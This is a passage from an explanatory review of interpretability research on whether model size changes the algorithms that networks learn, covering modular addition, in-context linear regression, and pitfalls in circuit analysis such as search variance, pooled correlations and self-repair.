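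The boundary also describes only a minority of the networks. Zhong and colleagues excluded any network whose main components did not closely follow a circular pattern, which left 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the excluded networks, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add. Deeper networks thus seem to learn something else more often, but nobody has shown that it is a different algorithm rather than a familiar one that is harder to recognise.

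### Are they the same algorithm after all?

Two later papers by an overlapping group of researchers dispute the distinction. The first, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single, more general algorithm.

They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones. Modulo 12, a sum's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine the sum. If the remainders are 2 and 0, the sum must be 8, because no other number from 0 to 11 has both. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

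A prime number like 59 can't be split this way, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. At frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, since 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 modulo 59. The numbers closest to 20 are 6, 13, 27 and 34. At frequency 3, numbers that differ by 20 are neighbours, and those closest to 20 are 39, 0, 40 and 1. If one group of neurons raises the scores of 20 and the first set, and another raises the scores of 20 and the second, only 20 gets a large increase from both. The network adds up these contributions and gives the answer with the highest total.

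The evidence comes from networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to a sum of two waves of the same frequency, one depending on a and the other on b. In many of the networks, replacing the neurons' activity with fitted waves left the accuracy at 100%. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

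They also worked out how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random from those available for a modulus of n, and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then with probability at least ρ, the correct answer's score exceeds every other by more than δm. For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough. Making n a hundred times larger raises this only to nine. The calculation uses clock-type scores, without the pizza's extra factor, but the number of frequencies in trained pizza networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

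#### What depends on the level of description

The two papers use "algorithm" differently. Zhong and colleagues mean the way a network combines a and b at one frequency. McCracken and colleagues mean the strategy of the whole network, and they accept that very different circuits can implement it. The disagreement is like one over whether sorting a list in ascending order and sorting it in descending order count as the same algorithm.

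The general description rules out a network that memorises a table of answers, but it is broad. An approximate coset can be any stretch of the circle, even all of it, so almost any neuron with a wave-like response fits the definition. The well-supported part of the claim is that the networks use such neurons at a small number of frequencies.

To predict how a compressed network will fail, we also need to know whether it is a pizza or a clock network, not just that it uses periodic signals. If we damage a pizza network so that only one frequency is left, it will fail on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other, whereas a clock network's errors won't depend on the difference between the two numbers.

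Size still has effects at the general level. In one-layer networks, neurons that mixed two frequencies became rarer as width increased. Depth had a larger effect. A one-layer MLP that received the numbers as simple labels, without learned vectors, used all 29 frequencies available for n = 59. Networks with more layers used far fewer. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and they consider it possible that the networks learn something significantly different that everyone has missed.

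#### Does the clock exist?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It argues that networks with normal and constant attention use the same algorithm, even in detail, and that the clock algorithm "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their argument rests on the two waves in each first-layer neuron. Because a + b = b + a, a network has reason to give both waves the same starting point φ. In that case

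cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

The right-hand side contains the same factor as the pizza's midpoint, and the neuron's input shrinks to zero when a and b are opposite. So a layer of such neurons receives only the midpoints, which fill a disc, whereas a clock would need points on a circle.

They compared hundreds of trained networks and found that the starting points nearly always matched, to almost the same degree with normal and constant attention. They also downloaded a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation among first-layer neurons of the same frequency, and the points formed a disc. The first layer gave similar results in networks with one, two and three layers.

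Unlike the other designs, an MLP that received the two vectors side by side, instead of added together, kept a and b separate in its first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count it as part of the same family, because adding the coordinates for a and b turns its representation into the disc.

These results make it doubtful that networks with normal attention perform the pure clock computation, but they don't explain why the two networks in the table above behaved so differently when reduced to one circle. Both findings could be right if later steps in the normal-attention network even out the signal's strength before the output. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used 1,024 neurons per layer throughout, so they did not test whether width matters. The boundary that Zhong and colleagues found still marks a change in how networks respond to their inputs, even if "clock" is the wrong name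 for the algorithm on one side.

### Linear regression from a prompt

In the second task, each prompt contains examples of an unknown linear rule. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its output is y = w · x, where w is a list of d weights that changes from prompt to prompt. The network has to predict y for a new x. It can't memorise the rules because it never sees the same one twice.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced this test and found that a transformer did about as well as least squares, the standard method. With 20 weights to find, least squares needs 20 examples to make no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

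Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, asked whether the method depends on the transformer's size. They compared its predictions with those of known estimators:

- One step of gradient descent starts from an initial guess for w and moves it once in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest.
- Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared length of w, which pulls the weights towards zero. Its solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X contains the inputs and y the outputs.
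- Ordinary least squares is the same formula with λ = 0. If several rules fit the examples exactly, it takes the one with the smallest weights.

Suppose there is one weight and the prompt gives two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4. The last column of the table shows what each method would predict for x = 3 if gradient descent starts from zero with a step size of 0.05 and λ is 1.

| Depth of transformer | Closest estimator | Prediction in the example |
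|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | One step of gradient descent | 3 |
| 2 to 4 layers | Ridge regression | 5 |
| 8 or more layers | Ordinary least squares | 6 |

Gradient descent matched the one-layer network better than the other candidates did, but the match was still poor. Akyürek and colleagues saw a similar sequence when they varied the width on problems with 16 weights. Whether they varied depth or width, they chose the other dimensions to suit, so networks that differed in depth could also differ in width and number of heads.

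#### How they measured the match

Their main measure was the average squared difference between the transformer's and the estimator's predictions on the same prompts. They also fitted a linear rule to the transformer's predictions on many new inputs and compared the rule's weights with the estimator's.

The comparison between networks of different sizes used prompts with fewer examples than the rule has weights. With enough noise-free examples, every exact method finds the true rule, so the predictions don't show which method a network uses. With fewer examples, the methods can make different predictions, so short prompts serve the same purpose as flipped labels.

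Both measures depend only on predictions, so they can show that a shallow transformer and a deep one compute different functions of the prompt, but not how each model computes its function. For example, a program could find the least-squares answer by inverting a matrix, by updating its solution one example at a time, or by taking many small steps towards it.

One algorithm can also produce two different estimators. In the example above, repeated steps of gradient descent give weights of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approach the least-squares answer of 2. Ridge regression gives 1.67, which lies between the second and third steps. A one-layer network that takes one step, a four-layer network that takes a few and a 16-layer network that takes many would therefore produce much the same sequence as in the table, all using the same operation. The deeper networks would be longer versions of the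 shallower ones, as Csordás and colleagues found for Qwen.

Ridge regression and least squares may be especially close, because they share a formula, with λ set to zero for least squares. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the outputs, their large transformers matched ridge regression too, with λ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights. This λ gives the best possible predictor for such data. A network can therefore match ridge regression either because it is small or because its data is noisy.

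They probed a trained network on problems with four weights, and could recover Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. They call this evidence preliminary. Xᵀy appears in the formulas for both gradient descent and ridge regression, so finding it does not favour either. They also did not intervene to test whether the network uses it.

### Later corrections

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reported that trained transformers behaved much like gradient descent or an improved version of it, including on inputs unlike those in training. The match was worse in deeper networks.

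Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, offered a different explanation for deep networks. They read a prediction from each layer in turn and found that it improved too fast for gradient descent. The predictions followed the iterations of Newton's method, with each middle layer doing the work of about three. Newton's method can find 1/s without dividing, by improving a guess m with the rule

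m′ = 2m − sm²

In the example above, the sum of the squared inputs, s, is 5, and the weight is 10m. Starting from m = 0.1, Newton's method moves the weight from 1 to 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the answer. Both end at the least-squares answer, so comparing their final predictions would not reveal the difference.

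Other studies give reasons to doubt that transformers use any textbook method. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, argue that trained transformers, unlike least squares, fail to generalise to prompts outside their training distribution. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) found that a 12-layer transformer did much worse than gradient descent when the outputs came from an unfamiliar distribution. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that transformers' error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude higher than gradient descent's, even when the examples fully determined the answer.

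Another test alters prompts to force a chosen wrong prediction. If a transformer computed least squares, a prompt that misled it should mislead least squares in the same way. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) found that the two often gave quite different predictions on such prompts, especially when the chosen prediction was far from anything in training.

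So the original match holds mainly for prompts like those in training. A network can also mix methods. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer that mainly uses a direct formula, computed through layer normalisation, but has another mechanism that improves the fit. Proofs that a transformer could run a given estimator, such as the one for ridge regression in *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), do not show which method a trained network uses.

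### What this implies for language models

The modular addition experiments are stronger evidence that size can change an algorithm. Networks of different widths gave the same correct answers, but they responded differently to their inputs and got different sums wrong when reduced to one frequency. This refutes the general assumption that networks with the same data and the same answers must work the same way, provided we describe the algorithm in enough detail to tell the two cases apart. The regression experiments are weaker evidence because the shallow and deep networks made different predictions and may have run the same procedure for different numbers of steps.

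These two tasks can't show how often width or depth changes the algorithm a language model learns. Researchers chose them because they have several known solutions, which makes a change of algorithm more likely than in a typical task. Each network also learned only one task, while a language model uses the same heads and MLPs for many, which may favour whichever method reuses existing parts. In modular addition, the boundary also depended on an attention rate, which ordinary language models don't have because they all use normal attention. With normal attention, the only evidence of a switch with width is a single network found after several tries.

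The closest comparison in language models is Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic study, which found no such switch between Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

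## How can a real change of mechanism be told from a measurement artefact?

Researchers have to infer a language model's mechanism from probes, ablations and circuits, and any of these can give different results for two models that compute their answers in the same way. Even the circuit for a single model is uncertain, because circuit-search programs can return a different one on each run.

### Different circuits that do the same job

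Suppose two searches each find a circuit of 40 connections, or edges, and the circuits share 10 edges. Their Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined, is 10/70, or 0.14. Circuits with this little overlap may not be different mechanisms, because each may restore most of the behaviour on the other's inputs. Information can often reach the same place in a network by several routes. A search that removes edges one at a time may keep only one of these routes, and a small difference in the prompts can determine which one it keeps.

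Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for this effect in five Pythia models. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to repeat the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They used an automated search to extract 75 circuits, three for each combination of model and condition.

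| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Edges common to all five conditions | Benefit to other conditions, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 74% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 51% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 36% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 39% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 27% | 97% |

Larger models' circuits for rare and common words are less specialised than their edges alone suggest, as the last column shows. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all conditions, added those found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose by 76 percentage points on the condition the edges came from and by 73 on the others. Edges that look specific to rare words therefore help almost as much with common ones. The small difference was no longer significant when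 the researchers ablated edges using average activations instead of activations from another prompt.

Most of the structural variation comes from the search itself. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from two searches on the same band overlapped hardly more than circuits from searches on different bands, but circuits from repeated searches performed almost equally well on each other's test prompts.

The team also ran an intervention that does not depend on circuits, replacing the residual stream at the last token of one prompt with that from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The models copy rare and common words in the same way, even though their activations contain information about word frequency, concentrated in 12 to 32 dimensions. A researcher who decoded this information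 might wrongly infer separate mechanisms for rare words and common ones.

The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, since the rare-word circuits have more edges. Their results on subject–verb agreement fit this explanation, because the rare-word circuits for that task were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

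To check that these tests can detect a real difference in mechanism, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the network should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLPs. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

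These comparisons show how different two circuits can look when the mechanism hasn't changed. All of them are between circuits in the same model, so we can't conclude from them whether Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B copy words in the same way.

This affects any rule based on overlap. *Cross-Scale Transfer*, a proposed protocol for comparing GPT-2 models of three sizes, matches components by role and relative depth, then calculates the share of the larger model's circuit that has a counterpart in the smaller one. It classes the circuit as independent of scale if the share is above 70%, and as specific to one scale, and probably an artefact of model size, if it is below 30%. In the example above, the share is 10 out of 40, or 25%, so two interchangeable circuits would fall in the lowest class. Even two equally large circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.39, the figure for repeated searches in Pythia-1.4B,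 share only about 56% of their edges, which is below the 70% threshold. Components matched by role will probably overlap more than individual edges do, so the thresholds may be less misleading in practice. The protocol also checks that the matched components reproduce the behaviour, which is better evidence than overlap.

The way researchers test a circuit can also create a size effect. A strict test keeps only the edges that the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, which lets information through on routes the search rejected. For the edges common to all conditions, the looser test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B. An incomplete circuit can therefore appear complete, and the error is greatest in the largest model.

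### Trends that come from pooling the sizes

Suppose every circuit in a small model uses about 30% of the model's edges and shares 70% of those edges with the circuits for other conditions, while every circuit in a large model uses 3% and shares 30%. If we pool the circuits from both models, circuit size and overlap correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated within each model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that correlations across models often disappeared or reversed within single models. The correlation between a circuit's relative size and its share of common edges was 0.96 across all five models, but averaged 0.01 within single models. They compared measures of circuit structure with measures of performance, and the pooled correlation disappeared or reversed within models in 47 of 80 pairs. The same happened in 66 of 80 pairs that compared structure with internal representations.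 Someone who pooled the models could conclude that circuits with more common edges work better, when the two quantities are correlated only because both differ between models.

The remedy is to report each correlation within each model size as well as across sizes. The pooled figures still reflect real differences between the models, but parameter count may not be the cause. Pythia-70M copied the right word only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on the band, compared with at least 93% for the other models. The researchers think this difference in accuracy is probably the main reason performance measures varied between models.

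### One task, several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to treat a task as having one mechanism when it has several. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that a standard circuit search would not reveal the error. The study measures a circuit's faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the average logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and "nothing" means the model with every edge ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model.

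In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on addition problems had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box. A circuit found on entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of both tasks then returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Only 28% of its edges were in both original circuits, and nearly all the rest were in one or the other. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

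They next asked whether the same could happen within one task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but keeping the rule for the right answer, and tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit from one variant scored lower on the other variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain.

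| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one of the two does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The best evidence for separate mechanisms is the seven pairs in which transfer failed in both directions, all from entity binding and indirect object identification. A one-way failure is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. Edge overlap was again a poor guide to transfer, since its median was 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

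The copying study's finding of broad transfer is compatible with this study's finding of frequent failures. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the steps of copying, but adding a third person to a sentence or asking about a later object may require different steps.

Larger models usually solve more kinds of item, so searching for circuits using each model's correct answers can make the same mechanisms look different across sizes. Suppose a small model and a large one both use mechanism A on active sentences and mechanism B on passive ones. The small model solves 90 active sentences and 10 passive ones, and the large model solves 90 of each. Mechanism A is then involved in 90% of the small model's items but only half of the large model's, so the large model's circuit will contain far more of B.

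Comparing the models separately on each variant avoids this, provided researchers know which variants matter. If they don't, they can group prompts by which edges contribute most to the answer and search for a circuit in each group. The data-driven study tried this with automatic clustering, which completely separated prompts from different tasks. For the seven pairs with two-way failures, clustering mostly put the two variants in different groups, but the resulting circuits divided clearly by variant in only four cases. Random grouping produced some division in two cases. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so its groups are only hypotheses to test.

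### Networks that compensate for damage

When researchers ablate part of a network, they measure the output after the rest of the network has responded to the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large because later layers might need the missing output. On 1,209 factual prompts, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit after ablations in the middle of the network. Later attention layers contributed more than usual, and late MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less.

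If this self-repair varies with model size, it can look like a change of mechanism. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the answer's logit in both a small and a large model, but the small model restores 20% of any loss and the large one restores 70%. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.8 in the small model and 0.3 in the large one. The large model seems to rely on the head much less, even though the head contributes the same amount in both intact models.

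Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablations of single heads in several model families and sizes. Its amount varied widely between heads, and even between tokens for the same head, so there is no simple correction for it. They measure it as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

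Some self-repair involves no backup component at all, only the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale S. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head that adds 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale would account for nearly all the self-repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

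Researchers can reduce the problem by holding the scale fixed during an ablation, by using path patching, or by replacing a head's output with its output on another prompt instead of zero. They can also report both direct and total effects, since a gap between them reveals the repair. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. If that is right, self-repair is unlikely to explain why removing induction heads had so little effect on few-shot accuracy in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models.

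Direct effects have their own bias, because later layers may undo what a layer has written even without an ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models tend to partly cancel the output of the previous layer. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Phi. A direct effect may therefore overstate a layer's lasting contribution more in Llama than in GPT-2. The pattern appeared at different sizes within the five families, so a researcher comparing a small GPT-2 model with a large Llama model could mistake a family difference for an effect of scale.

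### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect score on a causal test may not identify the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR. Many of its circuits computed XOR without error, and most individual circuits could be consistently interpreted as more than one series of logic gates.

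The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry out its steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and counted how often the two then gave the same output. Two different algorithms matched the XOR network perfectly, each in several places.

If one team finds algorithm A in a small model and another finds algorithm B in a large one, but nobody has tested B in the small model or A in the large one, both algorithms might fit both models. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with network size. If language models behave similarly, a large model will be more likely to pass a test for whichever algorithm a researcher has in mind. The problem may be less severe on real tasks,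 because XOR has only four possible inputs, while a language task has many more on which two algorithms could disagree.

### Harder items, lucky guesses and random seeds

Harder items can change a measurement even if the mechanism stays the same. In the copying study, Bayat Makou and colleagues used the logit lens to find the depth at which each model's answer settled. The relative depth was 0.78 to 0.90 for rare words and 0.61 to 0.72 for common ones. A model that solves more of the rare-word items will therefore seem to finish its computation later on average.

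Using only items that both models answer correctly removes much of this difference but leaves in lucky guesses. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 40% of the items in a two-choice test and guesses the rest. It scores 70%, and 30 of every 70 correct answers are guesses, so a circuit search on those items would mix a mechanism with noise. If the model has to answer each item correctly in three wordings and its guesses are independent, the share of guesses falls from 43% to about 16%.

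Training also introduces chance differences between networks. For the task with two rules, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Seven learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy, but in one of them the ablations did not show the clean division between attention heads and MLPs. Networks of the same size, trained on the same data to nearly the same accuracy, can evidently depend on their components in different ways.

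### A test for a mechanism shift

The remedies fit together into one procedure, which an invented example can illustrate. A small and a large model both complete "The pen is in box B, the cup is in box F. Box B contains the" with "pen". Early results suggest that the small model goes by order: box B was the first box mentioned, so it gives the first object mentioned. The large model seems to go by clause, finding box B and copying the object mentioned with it. A researcher could test this in six steps:

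1. Choose prompts that both models solve in several wordings. Analyse questions about the first box separately from questions about the second, in case they involve different mechanisms.
2. Take both models from one family with the same training data, and use the same circuit search, type of ablation and rule for setting circuit size. Comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5, for instance, would also change the type of attention.
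3. Repeat the analysis on several random seeds of each size, with at least three circuit searches per model. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend five for models with 1 billion parameters or more. A difference between sizes counts only if it exceeds the variation within each size.
4. Compare the models at matching relative depths, over a range of layers. A single layer can mislead, as the reversal of truth probes within a few layers showed.
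5. Test both hypotheses in both models on ordinary prompts. To test for order, replace the activation thought to mean "first box" with one from a prompt that asks about the second box, and see whether the answer changes to "cup". To test for clauses, exchange the activations thought to link each object to its box.
6. Find a prompt on which the two mechanisms must disagree, and write down the prediction before running it. On "The lamp is old, the pen is in box B, the cup is in box F. Box B contains the", a model that goes by order should answer "lamp", and one that goes by clause should answer "pen".

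Step 5 exchanges descriptions of the steps rather than the circuits, because a head in one model has no exact counterpart in the other. If each hypothesis passes in only one model, and the answers in step 6 split as predicted across most seeds, that is good evidence of a mechanism shift. If both hypotheses pass in both models, the interventions have not distinguished them, and a split in step 6 may just mean that the odd sentence about the lamp triggered some other computation.

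If both models answer "pen", the hypothesis about the small model is wrong or incomplete. The small model might count only objects that are in boxes, for example. The researcher would then have to revise the hypothesis and find a new prompt for which the two mechanisms would produce different answers.
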